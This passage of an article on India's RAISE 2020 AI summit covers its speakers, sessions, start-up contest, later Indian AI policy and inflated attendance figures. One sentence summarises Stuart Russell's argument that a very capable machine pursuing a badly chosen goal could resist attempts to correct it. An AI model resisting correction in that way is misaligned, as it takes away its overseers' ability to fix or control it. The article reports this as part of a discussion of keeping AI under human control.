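Verdier's three conditions closely resemble Modi's and Microsoft's, so the French ambassador, the Indian prime minister and an American company used similar terms. The published remarks do not include harder questions, such as whether a system approved in one country should need fresh approval in another.

GPAI, the intergovernmental body India had joined in June, had a session two days earlier on "bridging the gap between theory and practice". The advance notice in India Education Diary lists four speakers: Daniela Rus, director of the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Sarkar; and Umakant Soni of the company AI Foundry. Milind Tambe of Google Research India was due to speak the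 same day on the research needed for responsible AI. It is unclear whether Rus, Russell and Tambe took part, and no remarks by them at the summit are known.

### Explainable AI and human control

The 7 October session on explainable AI concerned methods for showing why a system produced a particular result. One common method is to change a single detail, such as the income on a loan application, and measure how much the system's answer changes. By repeating this for each detail, a bank can estimate which ones mattered most. Such methods could help put Modi's call for transparency into practice, although an explanation can be misleading, and it is of limited use to a rejected applicant who cannot appeal.

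The announced speakers were Arati Deo of the consulting firm Accenture and Rushi Bhatt of LinkedIn. A researcher's list of talks on Lab1055's website also has an October 2020 entry for RAISE titled "Regulations for Responsible AI and Explainable AI". The title combines the names of two sessions, so the researcher probably spoke at both. The entry does not summarize the talks.

Loss of human control over AI came up mainly in the opening speeches. Modi asked how people would "retain this intellectual edge over machines" and said human intelligence should stay "always a few steps ahead of AI". His only suggestion for doing this was to think about how AI could increase people's own abilities. According to The Quint, Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, predicted that machine intelligence would exceed the combined rational intelligence of all humans within decades, but said AI would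 never replace the human mind. If Ambani's forecast is right, people will not stay ahead of AI in the way Modi hoped and will need other ways to control it.

Russell would have been the obvious person to discuss those means. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* argues that a very capable machine pursuing a badly chosen goal could resist attempts to correct it, and that designers should therefore make machines uncertain about what people want. R. S. Sharma, the head of India's telecoms regulator, and R. Chandrashekhar of the Centre for The Digital Future were also due to hold a fireside chat on 7 October about "keeping humans at the center" of AI. The title could refer equally to control or to designing products around their users.

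None of the reported remarks explains how people could stop or correct an AI system that was acting against their wishes.

### Criticism and later policy

Outside coverage of the summit in October 2020 was mild. In an overview for the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, Kunwar Arpit Singh mostly follows the official releases and ends by warning that "the issue of privacy and legality" will arise as machine learning spreads. The Quint's remark about black boxes referred to algorithms in general. Neither criticized the organizers directly, and no reply from the organizers is known.

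The release on the last day does not mention a finished version of the promised action roadmap. It is unclear whether the government published one later.

The best-documented successor to RAISE is AI Pe Charcha (roughly "a discussion on AI"), a series of online panels. According to IndiaAI's *Five innovative ideas from AI Pe Charcha*, the series was meant to "continue the discussions started during the international summit". Abhishek Singh of NeGD hosted the sessions, and Srivathsa moderated the first, on using AI in public services.

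Before the summit, NITI Aayog released *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), a draft working document open for comment until 20 August 2020. Srivathsa praised the draft during the panel on 6 October. The draft repeated the 2018 strategy's case for rapid adoption of AI, including the hope that India would become an "AI Garage" for 40% of the world by exporting AI products to other emerging economies.

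NITI Aayog published the final principles in February 2021. The seven cover safety and reliability, equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection of positive human values. They overlap heavily with Microsoft's six principles, as most such lists do.

A later paper in the series, from November 2022, applied the principles to facial recognition. In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues (2024) call it the only official Indian publication on the technology when they wrote. Police forces were already using facial recognition, and Delhi's police counted an 80% similarity between two faces as a match. The lower the threshold, the more innocent people a system will flag. Parthasarathy and colleagues consider Delhi's threshold arbitrary. They want the authorities to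 ask whether AI is needed and to assess its likely effects before using it. This is a fuller version of the clearance Ravindran proposed at RAISE.

Ravindran, a RAISE speaker, later chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY published in November 2025. The guidelines rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures rather than a new AI act. His role does not show that the summit influenced them.

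In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) try to align their proposals with the guidelines. They want public projects to use the smallest AI system that can do the job, partly because smaller systems are often easier to govern. The first step in their checklist for developers is to establish that the project needs AI, and they call for human oversight of high-stakes decisions. They also concede that an efficient system can still be unjust.

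In February 2026, MeitY organized another international meeting in New Delhi, the India AI Impact Summit, part of a series of government AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. It drew much sharper criticism than RAISE had. Amnesty International argued in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that facial recognition and automated public services had already led to discrimination and exclusion in India, and that the organizers had failed to involve the communities affected. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) summarizes criticism that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable regulation.

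Some critics also objected to India's existing rules and wanted limits on the government's power as well as on companies. Before the 2026 AI summit, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published a report on AI and Indian democracy. Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance* (2026) describes their concerns about censorship, including over a rule that gave online platforms three hours to block AI-generated content deemed "unlawful".

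Modi defended India's approach at the G7 summit in June 2026, though he was not replying directly to the critics. Prokerala's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026) reports that he presented five guiding principles under the acronym MANAV, including "accountable governance" and "accessible and inclusive" AI. He said the real test of AI was how much it empowered ordinary people, which is close to the idea behind the 2020 summit's name.

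## Who spoke and how many people took part

MeitY counted more than 320 speakers from 21 countries in its review of the year, which Kanishk Social Media's *MEITY* (2021) and Indian Bureaucracy both reposted. The review calls them all "keynote speakers", which would mean more than six keynotes per session. IndiaAI gives the same total for keynote speakers and panelists together, which is more plausible. The earlier release on the opening mentioned about 300 speakers.

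No complete list of speakers is known. Government releases on 5, 6 and 9 October name 44 people who spoke at or moderated sessions. IndiaAI's articles and Pandey's report add 19 more, not counting start-up founders who only pitched their products. The table groups these 63 people by employer.

| Group | People named | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies, including their Indian branches | 18 | Brad Smith (Microsoft), Gaurav Aggarwal (Google Research) |
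| Indian government and public bodies | 16 | Ajay Sawhney (MeitY), R. B. Udhayakumar (Tamil Nadu's IT minister) |
| Indian companies and trade associations | 9 | Mukesh Ambani (Reliance Industries), Debjani Ghosh (NASSCOM) |
| International organizations | 6 | Elaine Tan (Asian Development Bank), Shashank Ojha (World Bank) |
| Universities and research institutes | 5 | Mausam (IIT Delhi), Ivan Oseledets (Skoltech, Russia) |
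| Civil society and nonprofits | 5 | Urvashi Aneja (Tandem Research), Vilas Dhar (McGovern Foundation) |
| Foreign governments and the European Commission | 4 | Henri Verdier (France), Tim Bradley (Australia) |

This tally covers about a fifth of the speakers and favors prominent people. The release on 6 October, in India Education Diary, counts 55 experts that day but names only 16. No similar release is known for 7 or 8 October, which together had 26 of the 46 items on the four full days.

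Even so, the releases alone probably don't explain the large share of company speakers. Microsoft had at least ten people on the program, five of whom are known to have spoken, and IBM had at least six. At least 18 of the 63 were women, including the four named members of UN Women's all-women panel.

The civil society speakers came mostly from foundations, AI associations and research groups. None of the 63 represented a digital rights group, a trade union or a farmers' organization, although speakers discussed jobs, farming and technology that can be used for surveillance. No official from the United States or China, the two leading countries in AI, appears in the releases or the agenda.

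The advance notices list many more people, but being listed is weak evidence that someone spoke. India Education Diary's *Industry leaders to address sessions on using AI for health, education, inclusion* lists Gargi Dasgupta of IBM, Vikram Dendi of Microsoft and Arvind Sivaramakrishnan of Apollo Hospitals for the pandemic session on 9 October. Of the three, only Sivaramakrishnan appears in the release on that day.

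The same notice has the fullest line-up for 8 October. Carl Benedikt Frey of the University of Oxford, who co-wrote a well-known 2013 study estimating that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, was due to discuss the future of work with Michal Rutkowski of the World Bank and Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho. The session on AI for learning was due to include staff from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, the head of India's National Skill Development Corporation, and Yasmin Ali Haque, UNICEF's representative in India.

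### The opening speeches

Four guests spoke before Modi on 5 October, each allotted five minutes on the IndiaAI agenda. Organiser reprinted the government's release with extracts from their speeches.

Ravi Shankar Prasad, the minister for electronics and IT, said the government had set up centers of excellence in AI and would open more to train young people. "Technology at times overwhelms us, but we welcome AI to generate development," he said. He expected India's large young population to supply the skilled workers. He also wanted AI to support digital inclusion, according to a telecoms trade report, *AI has potential to generate development, says government*. The published remarks don't include the number of centers or a training target.

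Mukesh Ambani of Reliance Industries argued that the data produced by over a billion Indians would make the country a leading AI power. Reliance owns Jio, India's largest mobile operator, so it stood to gain from policies that treated data as a national resource. Ambani's argument also leaves out a step, because developers can't do much with raw data until someone has collected it in a usable form, labeled it and obtained the right to use it. Raj Reddy's estimate that evening of 100,000 hours of recorded speech for each Indian language gives an idea of the work involved.

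Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said AI would "unlock USD 15.7 trillion in productivity by 2030" worldwide. The release wrongly lists him as "CEO, IBM India", and the trade magazine eGov repeated the mistake. The agenda and domain-b both identify him correctly. The head of IBM in India was Sandip Patel, whom the India Education Diary notice for 7 October lists as managing director for India and South Asia.

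Krishna's figure matches a 2017 forecast by the consulting firm PwC, but PwC attributed only $6.6 trillion of the total to productivity and the other $9.1 trillion to consumers buying more and better products. The release also repeats the $957 billion forecast from the summit's earlier notices, credits it to "independent studies", and adds that AI could raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3%. These numbers match a 2017 report by Accenture, which sells AI consulting and had two executives on the summit's program. But Accenture forecast an increase of 1.3 percentage points, which is much larger. It would raise annual growth from 6% to 7.3%, whereas a 1.3% increase would raise it to less than 6.1%. Both forecasts were estimates of what AI might do under favorable conditions, and both predated the pandemic.

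Reddy, a Turing Award winner, compared AI in 2020 with AI fifty years earlier. He said anyone could now use AI to translate between any two languages, ride in a self-driving car or play chess at grandmaster level. Only the chess claim was fully accurate. Google Translate covered just over 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of Arizona three days after the speech.

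Reddy expected AI to fit education to each student, let people watch any film in their own language, and "help eliminate lockdowns". The release does not explain how AI would help eliminate lockdowns. India had imposed one of the world's strictest that March.

Amitabh Kant of NITI Aayog gave the welcome address, and Sawhney was due to give the vote of thanks. Both then joined Reddy for the tech talk, which Abhishek Singh of NeGD moderated. The release does not quote the talk.

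### The closing session

The closing speeches are known only from the agenda. N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the Tata group's holding company, was due to give a 10-minute special address. Vala Afshar of the American software company Salesforce had the longest slot, a 20-minute keynote. Sawhney was to speak next, and Kant was to give the closing address.

The release on the last day, in Indian Bureaucracy, does not mention the closing session, which was scheduled to start at 7 pm. Officials may have written the release before the session finished. It does mention that Sawhney and Kant attended the roadmap discussion earlier that day, so they probably stayed for the end, but no closing remarks by any of the four are known.

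The agenda also lists two foreign guests: Murat Sönmez, a managing director of the World Economic Forum, and Isa Ali Ibrahim, Nigeria's minister of communications and digital economy. Neither appears in the release, and it is unclear whether they spoke. Another Nigerian official, Amina Sambo Magaji of the National Information Technology Development Agency, did take part that evening. Ibrahim had led that agency before becoming minister.

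### The start-up contest

Young companies had their own part of the program, a contest called the AatmaNirbhar Bharat AI Solution Challenge. "AatmaNirbhar Bharat" means "self-reliant India" and is the name of the government's campaign to strengthen domestic industry. According to Renigunta's *IT Ministry Announces AI Solution Challenge With a Cash Reward*, entries were open until 24 September, 12 days before the finalists appeared at the summit. It is unclear whether this contest replaced the one the government launched in February.

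MyGov, the government's platform for public participation, hosted the contest and published the official account, *Indian Entrepreneurs Solving Social Issues* (2020), which confirms the main figures in the release. The contest drew 299 applications. After an initial screening, a jury from universities, industry and government heard presentations from 40 applicants and chose 21 of them. Fifteen were winners, including those in second and third place, and six received special mentions.

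| Category | First place | Second and third places | Special mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | SigTuple | Artivatic Data Labs | LungXpert |
| Education | CogniAble | Indiavidual Learning (Embibe) | Hind AI Labs |
| Language | Haptik | Rezo.ai; Enixta | Gnani.ai; Devnagri |
| Mobility | Nayan | Uncanny Vision; RoadMetrics | None |
| Agriculture | TartanSense | Intello Labs | Megara Robotics |
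| Other | Sequretek and GingerMind.ai (joint) | Sirena Technologies | Matisoft |

SigTuple's system digitizes microscope slides of blood and urine so that software can help analyze them. TartanSense built a weeding robot that reduces the amount of chemicals a farmer needs per acre. GingerMind.ai's phone app identifies objects and reads text aloud for people with poor sight.

The contest also provides some detail on mobility that the sessions lack. Nayan used video from the public to find traffic hazards and violations, Uncanny Vision's software read number plates, and RoadMetrics warned drivers about poor road surfaces. The first two could also help the authorities track people's movements. MyGov describes what the products were meant to do but includes no test results.

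Nine of the 21 entrants came from Karnataka, whose capital, Bengaluru, is the center of India's technology industry. Three came from Delhi, two each from Haryana and Maharashtra, and one each from Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Telangana, Jharkhand and Kerala.

Ambani's Reliance group controlled two of the 15 winners, having bought majority stakes in Embibe in 2018 and Haptik in 2019. Haptik had also built the government's COVID-19 chatbot with MyGov earlier in 2020. By contrast, another winner, LungXpert, was the work of a university lecturer, Sasikaladevi N. MyGov does not name the jurors, so outsiders can't check for conflicts of interest, though none of this shows that the jury was biased.

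The finalists presented their work at the pitch fest on 6 October. IndiaAI reports that Shraddha Sharma, founder of the start-up news site YourStory, hosted the event. The panelists were Sawhney, Singh, MeitY's financial adviser Jyoti Arora, and R. Ramanan, who ran the government's Atal Innovation Mission.

Sources disagree about the prize money. According to Renigunta's report, the contest rules promised 2 million rupees, then about $27,000, to the top winner in each category. Kunwar Arpit Singh also writes that the award went to first-place winners. Elets's *RAISE 2020 Summit* reports that all 15 winners received 2 million rupees each. That would have cost 30 million rupees, compared with 12 to 14 million for the first places alone, depending on whether the joint winners shared a prize. MyGov's account does not mention money. It is more likely that only first-place winners received the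 award, since this matches the announced rules and two sources support it.

Elets also reports that Modi attended on the second day and announced the winners. The government's release on that day doesn't mention him, which would be surprising if he had been there.

### Registrations and attendance

The government updated its registration count throughout the week. The figures for 3 October come from domain-b, and the others come from government releases and MeitY's year-end review.

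| Date | Total | Countries | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Over 15,000 | Not given | Registered |
| Before the opening, in the notice for 7 October | 35,034 | 123 | Registered |
| Before the opening, in the notice for 8 and 9 October | 45,619 | 133 | Registered |
| 5 October | Over 61,000 | 140 | Registered |
| 6 October | Over 70,000 | 144 | Registered |
| 9 October | Over 79,000 | 147 | Participated |
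| Year-end review | Over 79,000 | 147 | Registered users |

Registrations roughly quadrupled between 3 and 5 October. The releases don't explain the increase, though late sign-ups are common for online events. About 18,000 more people registered after the summit opened, too late to watch all of it live.

The 9 October release changed "registered" to "participated". MeitY's later review gives the same number of people and countries but calls the people registered users, so the release almost certainly presented sign-ups as attendance, though many people who register for an online event never join it. Kunwar Arpit Singh's overview repeated the claim ten days after the release.

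The number of countries would include any country with even a single registration. No breakdown by country is known, so nearly all of the 79,000 could have been in India.

The only known estimate of actual attendance comes from IndiaAI, the government's own AI portal. It reports nearly 80,000 registrations, with close to 40,000 people "participating directly" through the event's online platform and many more watching on social media. About half of those who registered seem to have attended. The article calls the summit's scale and quality "unprecedented", but it does not explain what counted as participating. Someone who logged in for a minute may have counted as much as someone who watched all week. If the figure measured logins rather than people, it would count people again each time they logged in.

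Audiences for individual sessions were probably much smaller. If 40,000 people had each watched one of the 48 sessions, the average audience on the platform would have been about 830, or 2,500 if each had watched three. The opening, with the prime minister, presumably drew far more than a two-hour panel on supply chains, but no viewing figures for either are known.
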